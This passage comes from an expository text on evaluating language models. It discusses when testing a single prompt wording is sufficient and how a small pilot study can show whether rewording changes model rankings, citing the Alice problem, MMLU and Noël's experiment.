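A single wording can disprove a general claim. The Alice problem has one template, but a model that repeatedly fails it does not reliably solve simple problems about families, provided the question is clear and people can answer it. Success on that template supports a much narrower conclusion.

One wording is also enough when it is the only one that matters. A hospital that sends every patient record to a model with the same instructions needs to know how the model does with those instructions, and results with other instructions would be of little use. It would still need to test many different records, since those vary. Similarly, a linguist who wants to know whether a model understands "let alone" has to use that phrase but should vary the sentences around it.

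How much a single wording distorts model rankings depends on whether different wordings favor different models. A small pilot study can measure this before anyone builds the full test. The designer writes a few wordings, tests several models on all of them, and compares how much the gaps between models vary across wordings with the size of the gaps. On MMLU, the rankings were nearly the same after rewording, so someone who only wants the order of 23 models that range from very weak to strong can use the original questions. The same data would not show which of two models a point apart is better. In Noël's experiment, the rankings depended so heavily on the framing that one framing was almost worthless for comparing models.
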